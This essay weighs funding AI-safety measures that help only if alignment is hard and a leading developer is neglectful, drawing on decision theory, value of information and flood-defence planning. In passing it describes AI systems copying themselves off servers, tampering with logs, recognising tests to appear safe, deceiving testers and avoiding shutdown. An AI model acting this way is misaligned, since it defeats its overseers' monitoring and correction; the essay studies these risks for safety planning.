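# Choosing AI-risk interventions that pay off only in the worst case

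## An intervention that matters in only one future

Governments, charitable funders and AI companies spend money to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Much of that spending does some good however AI development turns out, but some of it helps only if development goes badly. Whether to fund such a measure depends on how likely the bad outcome is, how much the measure would help in that case, and whether anyone can see the outcome coming early enough to decide later.

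Suppose a funder can pay a small team to write monitoring software for AI companies. The software watches what a company's own AI systems do on its servers and raises an alarm when one of them tries to copy itself off the servers or tamper with the logs. It is deliberately crude, so it needs little computing power and engineers don't have to change how they work. Developers that take safety seriously won't use it, because they will have built something better. A developer that neglects safety will have no monitoring of its own, and might install the software because it causes so little trouble. The funder's money therefore buys protection only if a leading developer neglects safety. The team needs two years to write the software, so the funder has to decide before anyone knows whether that will happen.

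A *future*, or scenario, is one way AI development may go. Futures differ in how hard AI is to make safe and how much care developers take. The *worst future* is the one with the greatest harm among those under discussion. A *worst-case-only intervention*, such as the monitoring package, reduces harm in the worst future but has a cost and no benefit in the others. A *broad intervention* does some good in every future considered. Training more safety researchers might be one.

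### Deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire doesn't know which ones will burn, but it can estimate roughly how many will from decades of claims and set premiums accordingly. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for situations like this, in which people can calculate the probabilities. The funder has no comparable record, because when very powerful AI first arrives, there will be no earlier cases from which to estimate how often it leads to disaster.

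The funder faces *deep uncertainty*. RAND, an American policy research institute, defines this in its introduction to the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, as a state in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions, adds disagreement over which consequences to count. Later definitions draw on *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), in which Lempert, Popper and Bankes urged planners to ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

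The funder faces all of these problems at once. Researchers disagree about the model, specifically whether the training methods that make today's systems behave well will still work once systems can deceive their makers, and they also disagree about the probabilities. Even two people who agreed on every fact could still differ on how many years of delayed medical progress they would accept for a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe.

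Specialists in deep uncertainty are wary of what RAND calls "predict-then-act", which means settling on a forecast and then picking the policy that suits it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. For example, most forecasts of the Channel Tunnel's traffic left out low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferries would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still had not reached the predicted number of passengers.

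One reply, familiar from the dispute over climate scenarios, is that if experts decline to state probabilities, everyone else will supply their own, and those will be worse. This has some force for the funder, who must decide whether to pay, because outsiders will see that choice as a bet at some odds.

### How hard the problem is

The two usual ways of sorting AI futures both concern *misalignment*, when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. One way is by technical difficulty, which is how much work it would take to build very capable systems that are not misaligned, or that at least do no great harm if they are.

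The best-known version of this idea is in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic wrote that the difficulty of making AI safe could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible", and divided the spectrum into three parts.

In Anthropic's *optimistic* scenarios, the techniques of 2023 are already largely sufficient. Anthropic had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which replaces much of that feedback with a written set of principles. Catastrophic safety failures are unlikely in these scenarios whatever Anthropic does. The remaining dangers are misuse, toxic output, the effects of widespread automation and shifts of power between countries.

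In Anthropic's *intermediate* scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can avert it. These scenarios vary widely in difficulty. At the easier end, developers make steady progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. Towards the harder end, the best hope is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing and why from its internal computations.

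In the pessimistic scenarios, AI safety is essentially unsolvable. People cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are or dictate its values, so they must not build or deploy one. Safety researchers can then do little except prove that their work has failed, in time for governments and companies to stop. Anthropic also described a slightly less severe "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might halt AI progress while it works on the problem.

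Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. It considered a wide range plausible and warned that the most pessimistic might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

Three years of further work have not brought agreement, even inside Anthropic. Jan Leike, who works there, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, with a subtitle adding that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Both are well informed and have access to much the same evidence. They differ partly in emphasis, but a funder who asked each of them for the probability that alignment is a hard problem might get different numbers.

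Whether a problem counts as "hard" depends on the stakes and the time available. A problem that would take forty years of patient engineering to solve is hard if the systems arrive in four years. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the stakes of failure. *How hard a problem is alignment* starts from Chris Olah's finer scale of difficulty, on which one of the marks is the steam engine, and concludes that the work will "very likely not" be done in time.

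### How much care developers take

The other way to sort futures is by the AI developers in them. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) distinguished four regimes by an AI company's resources and willingness to reduce misalignment risk. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned.

In the *safety case* regime, developers are cautious enough that overall risk would be minimal if all of them acted the same way. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Shlegeris roughly set the standard at less than a 1% chance that the company's AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if the systems try hard to subvert the safety measures. He doubted that developers would hold themselves to this standard, because they compete with each other.

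The *rushed reasonable developer* shares the concern but lacks the time to implement its safety measures carefully, and can rarely err on the side of caution. The *rushed unreasonable developer* is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The funder's monitoring package is meant for this second kind of company. Such a developer, unwilling or unable to put much effort into safety measures, is called a *neglectful developer*.

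The *existential war* regime fits the scale less well. The developer's side is fighting an enemy, perhaps a hostile state or AI systems, and considers an enemy victory as bad as an AI takeover. The developer may be competent but take large risks because caution could lose it the war, so a package that only makes caution easier might not change its conduct much. The funder's choice concerns neglect, so the war regime can mostly be set aside.

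Shlegeris thought it quite likely that, if powerful systems come soon, at least some of the competing companies would show no more will than the neglectful developer. Companies don't describe themselves this way. In September 2026, OpenAI called for "extreme caution" and said that it would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. A funder who believed such statements would have little reason to pay for the package.

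### Why neglect needs a hard problem to become a disaster

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the two dimensions together in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He calls the technical facts the "problem profile". It covers such things as which kinds of training lead a system to scheme against its developers, and how much competitive ground a company loses by keeping its systems' reasoning legible to people. Nature sets the problem profile, and nobody can change it. The "competence profile" is how well civilisation responds, and that is to a large extent up to people. The chance of coming through is then a weighted sum over all the problem profiles that might obtain:

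P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure, given that profile)

Developers' care affects the last term, and how much depends on the profile. The reason is clear in Carlsmith's simple model of AI development. Every developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a *safety range*, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. Things go well as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

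If the problem is easy, simple techniques greatly extend the range in which models can be kept safe, and a careless company can push its frontier forward for years without leaving that range. Even a careless company would use these techniques, because customers do not want a model that ignores instructions. Anthropic notes that methods like human feedback are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". If the problem is hard, the safe range ends early. A developer then has to do research to extend it, run tests to find where it ends, and stop there even though competitors may not. A neglectful developer does little of this and leaves the safe range, perhaps without noticing that it had a limit.

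A careful developer facing a hard problem is also in a bad position, but it can do the research in an intermediate scenario and decline to build in a pessimistic one. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his view that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, being careful rather than negligent makes the most difference when the problem is hard but solvable.

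So the worst future in the funder's case is one where the safety problem is hard and developers neglect it. The claim that neglect is disastrous only in that future needs two qualifications. First, Hubinger points out that people could still fail in a world where training away easily detected bad behaviour was enough, and a sufficiently careless company might fail even there. Second, Carlsmith observes that when several companies are at the frontier, one company's caution does not guarantee another's. Whether a future counts as neglectful therefore depends on the least careful company with dangerous systems rather than the average one.

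### The choice in numbers

The example below illustrates the choice with invented figures and only two futures, the worst future just described and a "better future" that stands for every other combination of difficulty and care. Each figure is the total outcome, counting both the harm that occurs and the cost of the measure. Zero is the outcome in the better future when the funder does nothing.

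| Option | Worst future | Better future |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 |
| Worst-case-only measure | −80 | −2 |
| Broad measure | −97 | +3 |

The worst-case-only measure removes a fifth of the harm in the worst future and wastes 2 units in the better one. The broad measure improves the outcome by 3 units in either future, so doing nothing is never the best choice when the broad measure is available. A funder who can afford only one measure has to choose between these two.

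Let *p* be the probability of the worst future, so that the better future has probability 1 − *p*. Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding gives the expected outcome of each option:

- Do nothing: −100*p*
- Worst-case-only measure: −80*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −2 − 78*p*
- Broad measure: −97*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 100*p*

The worst-case-only measure beats doing nothing when −2 − 78*p* is greater than −100*p*, which is true when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. It beats the broad measure when −2 − 78*p* is greater than 3 − 100*p*, which is true when *p* is above 5/22, or about 22.7%.

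These are the *break-even probabilities*, and both follow from one rule. If a measure does better than the alternative by *b* in the worst future and worse by *c* in the better one, it has the higher expected outcome when *p* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). Against doing nothing, *b* is 20 and *c* is 2. Against the broad measure, *b* falls to 17 and *c* rises to 5, because the funder also gives up the good the broad measure would have done.

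Between the two thresholds, a funder can easily choose the wrong measure. At a probability of 15%, the expected outcomes are −15 for doing nothing, −13.7 for the worst-case-only measure and −12 for the broad one. A funder who compared the monitoring package only with doing nothing would correctly find it better and buy it, though the broad measure would have been a better use of the money. At 30%, the worst-case-only measure is better, at −25.4 compared with −27 for the broad one.

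The thresholds are only as accurate as the entries in the table. If the package removed 5 units of harm in the worst future instead of 20, perhaps because neglectful developers seldom installed it, the break-even probability would rise to 2/7 (about 29%) against doing nothing and to 5/7 (about 71%) against the broad measure. Even a funder who is quite sure that the future will be bad may therefore have no reason to buy a measure that would do little in that future.

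The two dimensions also make *p* harder to estimate than it looks. The worst future needs both a hard problem and neglect, so its probability is the probability of a hard problem multiplied by the probability of neglect *given* a hard problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the problem has a 40% chance of being hard. If half of the hard futures contain a neglectful leading developer, *p* is 20%, and the broad measure is better. If companies see the difficulty early and take more care as a result, the share might be a fifth, and *p* only 8%. But companies won't react to a difficulty they can't see, and if fast progress makes the problem harder and the companies more hurried at the same time, the share might be three fifths. Then *p* is 24%, and the worst-case-only measure is better. Modest disagreements about how difficulty and care are correlated are therefore enough to move *p* across both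 thresholds.

Carlsmith thinks that safety even under worst-case technical assumptions may be very difficult to achieve and is not necessarily the best target for the next unit of effort. But he is also disturbed by how many approaches amount to a plan to die if the problem turns out to be hard. In terms of the table, both attitudes are reasonable for someone who thinks the worst future is quite possible but is unsure whether its probability is above or below 22.7%.

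A funder in that position can decide without an exact probability if they know that *p* is safely above or safely below the threshold, or if they learn before the money is due which of the two futures is coming. The remaining questions are whether people can tell the futures apart in time to act on the difference, and what they should choose if they cannot.

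## How signals separate futures, and what waiting for them is worth

A funder can tell two futures apart only by observing a *signal*, something that happens more often in one than in the other. Suppose a leading AI developer disbands its safety team within the next year in 60% of worst futures and 10% of better ones. (These figures are invented, like all the others in the funder's example.) A funder who hears this news should think the worst future more likely than before, but not certain, since a careful company might break up the team to spread its members among the engineers. The worst future also remains possible if the team survives, because a neglectful company might keep it for show.

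How much more likely depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation in the worst future divided by its probability in the better one. For the disbanded team, the ratio is 60/10, or 6. The funder's *credence* in the worst future, meaning the probability they assign to it, then follows from a simple rule for odds:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, given worst future) / P(observation, given better future)

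A funder who starts with a credence of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. The news multiplies them by 6, which gives 6 to 4, or a credence of 60%. Silence is also evidence, because the team survives in 40% of worst futures and 90% of better ones. The ratio for silence is therefore 4/9, which lowers the odds to 1 to 9 and the credence to 10%.

An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged, however alarming or comforting it seems. In *indistinguishable futures*, all the evidence available before the decision is about equally likely under each future, so nothing the funder can observe in time has a ratio far from 1.

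The funder can combine several signals by multiplying their ratios, but only if the signals are independent within each future. One signal with a ratio of 6 would raise the credence from 20% to 60%, and a second, independent signal with the same ratio would raise it to 90%. If the second signal is only a newspaper report of the first, the credence should stay at 60%. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues warn in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) that indicators which depend on each other can give planners "an illusory sense of confirmation".

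### Misses and false alarms

A yes/no signal has a *hit rate*, the share of worst futures in which it appears, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of better futures in which it appears. Here they are 60% and 10%. A funder who treats the news as an alarm will miss 40% of worst futures and raise a false alarm in 10% of better ones, so the two error rates add up to 50%. In general:

miss rate + false-alarm rate = (1 − hit rate) + false-alarm rate = 1 − (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

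No other way of using the signal gives a lower sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A funder who always assumes the worst future never misses it but raises a false alarm in every better future, so the sum is 100%. Never assuming it also gives 100%, and assuming it only when the signal is absent gives 150%. The smallest possible sum is therefore 100% minus the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

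Statisticians call that gap the *total variation distance*. When the evidence is richer than a single yes or no, the distance is the largest difference between the probability of any set of observations in one future and its probability in the other. If the distance is 1, the funder can tell the futures apart without error, and if it is 0, the evidence doesn't help at all.

The sum counts both errors equally, but the funder should weight each by how much it loses. In the example, missing the worst future loses 17 units and a false alarm loses 5, so the break-even credence is 22.7% rather than 50%. From a starting credence of 20%, a likelihood ratio of 1.18 is enough to reach break-even. A signal with a lower ratio would leave the funder's choice unchanged, so the funder should pay nothing for it.

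### The value of waiting

The *value of information* is the expected result of choosing after a signal minus the expected result of choosing now. Compared with doing nothing, the broad measure gains 3 units in either future, while the package gains 20 in the worst future and loses 2 in the better one. At a 20% credence in the worst future, the package has an expected gain of 2.4, which is less than 3, so a funder who must choose now should take the broad measure.

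A funder who waits a year has a 20% chance of hearing the bad news (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). The credence then rises to 60%, and the package has an expected gain of 11.2. Without the news, the credence falls to 10% and the package's expected gain is only 0.2, so the funder takes the broad measure, which has an expected gain of 3. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.2 × 11.2 + 0.8 × 3, or 4.64, which is 1.64 more than the 3 from choosing now. Even a perfect signal would raise the expected gain only to 6.4, so no signal could be worth more than 3.4.

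This assumes that both measures work just as well a year later. In the example, the broad measure loses nothing by delay, but the package might. If the team starts a year late, the neglectful developer may already be running dangerous systems when the software arrives, and the benefit in the worst future might fall from 20 to 10. The signal might also be weaker. The table gives the expected gain from waiting in each case, compared with 3 from choosing now. The false-alarm rate is 10% throughout.

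| Hit rate | Package still removes 20 units of harm | Package removes only 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.64 | 3.44 |
| 30% | 3.62 | 3.02 |

With a hit rate of 30%, the news still raises the credence to 43%, but the absence of news lowers it only to 16%. If delay also halves the benefit, waiting gains only 0.02 units over choosing now. Waiting would be a mistake if a late start reduced the broad measure's value by even 0.03 units.

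The value of a signal also depends on what the funder believed before it, so two people who agree entirely about a signal can still disagree about whether to wait for it. If delay loses nothing, the stronger signal can change the choice only for someone whose credence starts between about 5% and 40%. Below that range, the broad measure is still better even after bad news, and above it, the package is still better even if no bad news comes. For the weaker signal, the range is about 9% to 27%.

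### Option value

Environmental economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. The OECD uses the term *quasi-option value* for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It credits the idea to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. The typical case is a wild valley that someone wants to build on. Nobody can restore the valley afterwards, whereas leaving it alone for ten years keeps both choices open. A planner who expects to learn more about the valley's value should therefore not build just because the average estimate slightly favours building.

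Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. For the funder, only the chance to learn is in doubt. If the futures remain indistinguishable until the money is due, keeping options open has no quasi-option value, because the funder will know no more at the end of the year than at the start.

The value of waiting also depends on what the funder compares it with. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, from the option value used in investment theory, which is the net value of waiting. Suppose the stronger signal is available, and delay reduces the value of the broad measure by 1 unit but doesn't affect the package. A funder who waits then expects to gain 3.84 with the signal and 2.4 without it, so learning is worth 1.44.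 But the funder could gain 3 by choosing at once, so the net value of waiting is only 0.84. The funder should use the net value to decide whether to wait, so an argument for delay based on the value of learning would overstate the benefit in this case.

Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that the Arrow–Fisher–Henry value never exceeds the value of information in the decision as a whole. Some of his conclusions need changing when the choice is not all or nothing. This often applies to funders, who can, for example, pay for half a team.

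The valley makes waiting look safer for the funder than it is. The funder can't recover money the team has spent, but it can't recover the year it spent waiting either. Waiting turns out to be the irreversible choice if a neglectful developer deploys a dangerous system before the package exists.

### Why different futures can look alike

Everything so far depends on the hit rate, and there are at least four reasons why it might be low.

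The signs that distinguish one future from another may come late, which has already caused confusion about sea-level rise. Houston and Dean argued that there was little evidence for the highest projections, because the acceleration in the records was far smaller than those projections required. Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, asked when the acceleration should become visible. They extended each of twelve sea-level records to 2100 along four pathways, from half a metre of rise to two metres, with 10,000 random versions of the natural ups and downs. In individual tide gauges, a significant acceleration would not show up consistently until the 2020s on the two higher pathways and the 2030s on the two lower ones. Its absence in 2014 was therefore expected on every pathway and was hardly evidence against any of them.

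The choice of test also mattered, because a poor one can have almost no chance of a hit for decades. Many earlier studies had compared rates of sea-level rise over periods of ten or twenty years. Haigh and colleagues found that, on the lowest pathway, someone using ten-year periods would probably not detect an unprecedented rate until after 2100, while someone using forty-year periods and the global record would detect it by the early 2020s.

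Anthropic expects something similar of AI. Some problems may arise only when systems are clever enough to understand their place in the world or to deceive people successfully. Until then, a company could search honestly and thoroughly and find nothing, whether the future will be hard or easy.

A system that is already dangerous may also behave well because people are testing it. An AI system that pursues its own aims might recognise a test and give the answers its developers want, whereas lead in drinking water does not react to the chemist. Anthropic compares the difficulty to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If dangerous systems pass a test as often as safe ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, and repeating the test doesn't help. A test's hit rate may also be lower on stronger systems than on weak ones, because stronger systems are better at recognising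 tests.

Neglectful developers can imitate careful ones. Publishing a safety policy is easy, and a neglectful company has good reason to do it because customers and regulators like to see one. Suppose that 95% of leading developers in better futures publish a policy and 90% of those in worst futures do. Publication then lowers the funder's credence in a worst future from 20% to about 19%. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A promise separates the two kinds of company only if a neglectful one would lose more than a careful one by making or keeping it. Giving outside inspectors the power to stop a release would be such a promise, provided the company couldn't easily take that power back.

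People may also disagree about what the same evidence means. Raso and colleagues distinguish *noise*, which is meaningless variation in the data, from *ambiguity*, where the data have several valid interpretations. More observations usually reduce noise, but they may not resolve ambiguity. Suppose a company announces that its testers caught a model deceiving them. One analyst takes this as a sign that deception is common and gives it a ratio of 6. Another takes it as a sign that the testers are doing their job, which they would mostly do in better futures, and gives it a ratio of 1/2. Both analysts began at 20%. The first is now at 60% and would buy the package, while the second is at 11% and would not. Ten more such announcements would widen the gap between them.

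Ambiguity in a signal matters only when its interpretations call for different choices. Raso and colleagues give the example of a town that would raise its levees in response to either heavier rain or changes in land use upstream, so it can simply monitor the river's flow. Similarly, a funder doesn't have to find out whether a company neglects safety from haste or from indifference if the monitoring package would help equally in both cases.

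### The presumption of danger

Anthropic claims that the most pessimistic futures may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which combines the first two causes. In 2023 the company added that signs of a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should always act on the assumption that it may be in such a scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not".

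It is hard to say what evidence would be sufficient. If the look-alike claim is true in full, every reassuring result from before very powerful systems arrive has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a hundred clean tests would leave the credence unchanged. Together, the claim and the rule would create a presumption of danger that is in effect permanent, since nothing could lift it until it was too late to matter. That position is coherent, but it would make little sense for a company that holds it to treat a good test result as progress.

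The rule also needs a number, because a person with a 2% credence in a pessimistic scenario can truthfully say that they "may be" in one. For the funder, evidence against the worst future is sufficient once it brings the credence in that future below 22.7%, since the broad measure is then the better choice. If the funder starts at 50% and each test would show the bad sign in 60% of worst futures and 10% of better ones, two independent tests without the sign are enough. If the sign would appear in only 30% of worst futures and still 10% of better ones, it takes five. If it would appear in only 5% of worst futures and 1% of better ones, it takes thirty, and they would all have to be independent. A system that can deceive one group of testers can probably deceive the next, in which case the later tests add very little.

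The funder's threshold of 22.7% already reflects the fact that overlooking a catastrophe is much worse than taking unnecessary precautions. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. The difference between them therefore can't also justify the rule, because a funder who lowers the threshold because of the stakes and then raises the credence for the same reason has counted the stakes twice. The rule is easier to defend when the people weighing the evidence stand to gain from a particular answer. A company that profits from releasing a system will be tempted to find the evidence sufficient, and a standing presumption at least makes it argue the case.

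Evidence can count against a pessimistic scenario if it would probably have looked different in that scenario. Inspecting a model's internal computations might provide such evidence, if the model has less control over them than over its answers. Researchers can also measure how good their tests are by training a model with a hidden fault and asking colleagues to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic considers the failure of its own safety techniques a key indicator that the problem is insoluble. The success of those techniques is reassuring only to the extent that they would have failed visibly if the problem were hard.

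Anthropic said only that the scenarios *might* look alike, so suppose that 60% of worst futures look exactly like better ones until it is too late. The safety team then disbands in 10% of those and in 60% of the rest, for an overall hit rate of 30%, which is the weaker signal in the table. Silence lowers the funder's probability of a worst future from 20% to 16%, and waiting is worth at most 0.62 units instead of 1.64. If Anthropic is partly right, the funder should expect to learn something by waiting, but not much from silence.

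### Preparing now and acting on a trigger

The funder can also prepare now and wait for a *trigger*, an observation chosen in advance, before starting the full response. For example, the money might pay for a design and a small core of code, with engineers ready to finish the package if a leading developer disbands its safety team. This works only if the signal precedes the harm by more than the *lead time*, which is how long the response takes.

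Coastal defence planners have thought about lead times for decades. Planning for the Thames Barrier began soon after the North Sea flood of 1953, but the barrier did not operate until 1982, according to the University of Southampton's *Earliest detection of sea level rise accelerations*. Detecting that the sea is rising faster could also take years, or more than a decade. If planners waited for that signal before starting on a new barrier, they might not have it until some forty years after the acceleration began.

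The Netherlands has set up a monitoring system to avoid this. Its Delta Programme, which prepares for floods and droughts, appointed ten experts to look out for changes that would affect its plans, as Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen describe in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (2018). Planners estimate when the present defences will no longer be good enough and subtract the lead time of the next measure to find the latest date for a decision. They then look for *signposts*, quantities such as river flow or sea level that would show a change before that date.

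To see how early the signposts would respond, analysts simulated records for a climate that warms by 4 °C by 2100. They counted a trend as detected when random variation alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. On this test, they would detect a trend in the yearly shortage of rain between about 2025 and 2035, in average summer river flow between 2035 and 2045, and in sea levels by 2035 on average. Large flood defences can take 20 to 30 years to put in place, so a decision made on a sea-level signal in 2035 might not protect anyone until 2055 or later.

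Haasnoot and colleagues therefore match the strength of the signal to the size of the response. A weak signal, which random variation might produce up to a quarter of the time, can be enough to start studies and preparations, but building an expensive dike normally requires a strong one. When the lead time is long and being late would be disastrous, they accept that waiting for detection can be too risky and the decision may have to be made before it.

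The study also found that the earliest signs are often not the most persuasive. Global sea level is close to the source of the change and responds early. Flood damage comes late and depends on many other things, but it is what convinces officials to act. The same is probably true of AI. A cut in safety staff might come years before a disaster and persuade few people, whereas an accident that persuades everyone could leave too little time for a two-year software project.

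Even a carefully designed trigger can fail. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, studied six sites on the New Zealand coast. They wanted to avoid a decade with five floods of a height that today has a 1% chance of being reached in any year. Floods that high are too rare to monitor usefully, so they used smaller ones. Their trigger was five floods in a decade at a height with a 5% yearly chance today, and their early signal was five at a height with an 18% chance. Across all sites and scenarios, the median starting year was 2030 for the signal decade, 2043 for the trigger decade and 2054 for the harmful decade.

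Eleven years may be enough to raise a sea wall, though perhaps not to move a town, and these figures are only medians. Stephens and colleagues had high confidence (80%) that the signal would come before the harm, but only medium confidence (50%) that the trigger would. They found it hard to choose a trigger that would reliably come in time without sometimes coming decades early. They also noted that decision makers tend to act after an extreme event, which is a good reason to agree on the trigger beforehand.

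A monitoring review in 2021 confirmed that sea level rise in the Thames estuary had accelerated over the last few decades, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*, but *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the rates matched those anticipated in the original plan. London's planners still had to move the deadline for choosing a new barrier or other long-term defence from 2050 to 2040. The defence must be working by 2070, as before, and *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the earlier decision allows enough time for planning and approval.

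The funder has a much shorter lead time but far worse data. Sea-level researchers have more than a century of measurements and a good understanding of why water rises. Nobody has comparable records of AI developers disbanding safety teams shortly before a catastrophe, so the 60% hit rate could be badly wrong.

Preparation can still be worth paying for. Suppose it would keep the package's benefit at 20 units after a year's wait, rather than 10. It then saves 10 units whenever the worst future comes and the signal appears, which has a probability of 12% with the stronger signal and 6% with the weaker one. The funder should pay up to 1.2 units for preparation with the stronger signal and 0.6 with the weaker one. If preparation costs 1 unit and the signal is weak, the funder should not prepare, because the expected gain would be only 2.62 units. Waiting unprepared has an expected gain of 3.02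 and buying the broad measure now has one of 3, so those two options are nearly equal.

A signal that arrives too late to act on is no better than a miss. If 60% of the worst futures show a visible sign, but half of those give less warning than the team needs, the useful hit rate is 30%. A team with two years of work left needs two years' warning. If preparation cuts the remaining work to six months, a sign that appears a year before the harm is early enough.

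## Can dangerous AI systems be recognised in advance?

The funder's worst future requires both a hard safety problem and a neglectful developer, and evidence from AI systems themselves is mostly about the first. Suppose, as before, that the funder gives the problem a 40% chance of being hard and expects neglect in half of the hard futures, which makes the worst future 20% likely. If neglect is still expected in half of the hard futures, the monitoring package becomes the better choice once the chance of a hard problem rises above about 45%. An observation slightly more than 1.25 times as likely with a hard problem as with an easy one would raise the chance that far. But even proof that the problem is hard would raise the probability of the worst future only to 50%.

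A ratio of 1.25 is a low threshold, and several recent findings may meet it. But informed people disagree about which ones do, and sometimes about whether a finding is good or bad news.

### What forecasters expect to learn by 2030

If people who are worried about AI and people who aren't expect different things in the next few years, events should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute investigated this in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

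The project brought together 22 people for eight weeks. The eleven in the "concerned" group were all specialists, while the eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of accurate prediction. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

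The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, or a similar group would find dangerous abilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their estimates. The concerned group would worry less if years of further progress produced no such finding. Even so, the institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap of almost 23 percentage points between the groups by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

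Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. Concerned participants mainly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while sceptics were watching for lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. AI's much-discussed near-term economic effects were not a strong crux for either group.

The 5% figure is less discouraging than it looks for anyone who hopes to learn by waiting, because it measures how far two camps would converge, and the funder only has to make up their own mind. The institute illustrated how informative the better questions were by describing an equivalent question for a sceptic who starts at 1%. This sceptic would go up to 3.4% if a certain event happened and down to 0.4% if it did not, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 for the event. Even at 3.4%, the sceptic would be far below both of the funder's thresholds. A funder who starts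 at 20% and accepts the same ratio for the worst future would rise to 46% and buy the package. The weakness of this calculation is that the ratio comes from people's guesses about how they would react.

Much of the disagreement was also about things nobody can check by 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction.

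Perhaps the funder could instead identify who predicts the near future best and trust their predictions about the distant future. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered predictions from 169 specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

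Across all 38 questions, which included topics such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. These results therefore give little reason to think the specialists are right about catastrophe, but they are only weak evidence that accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk are unrelated. Many of the questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur, so a forecaster who always predicted "no change" did well, and such a contest can't easily show who would recognise a rare disaster.

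Forecasts made this year already look dated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. To meet the definition, a system had to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The experts also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

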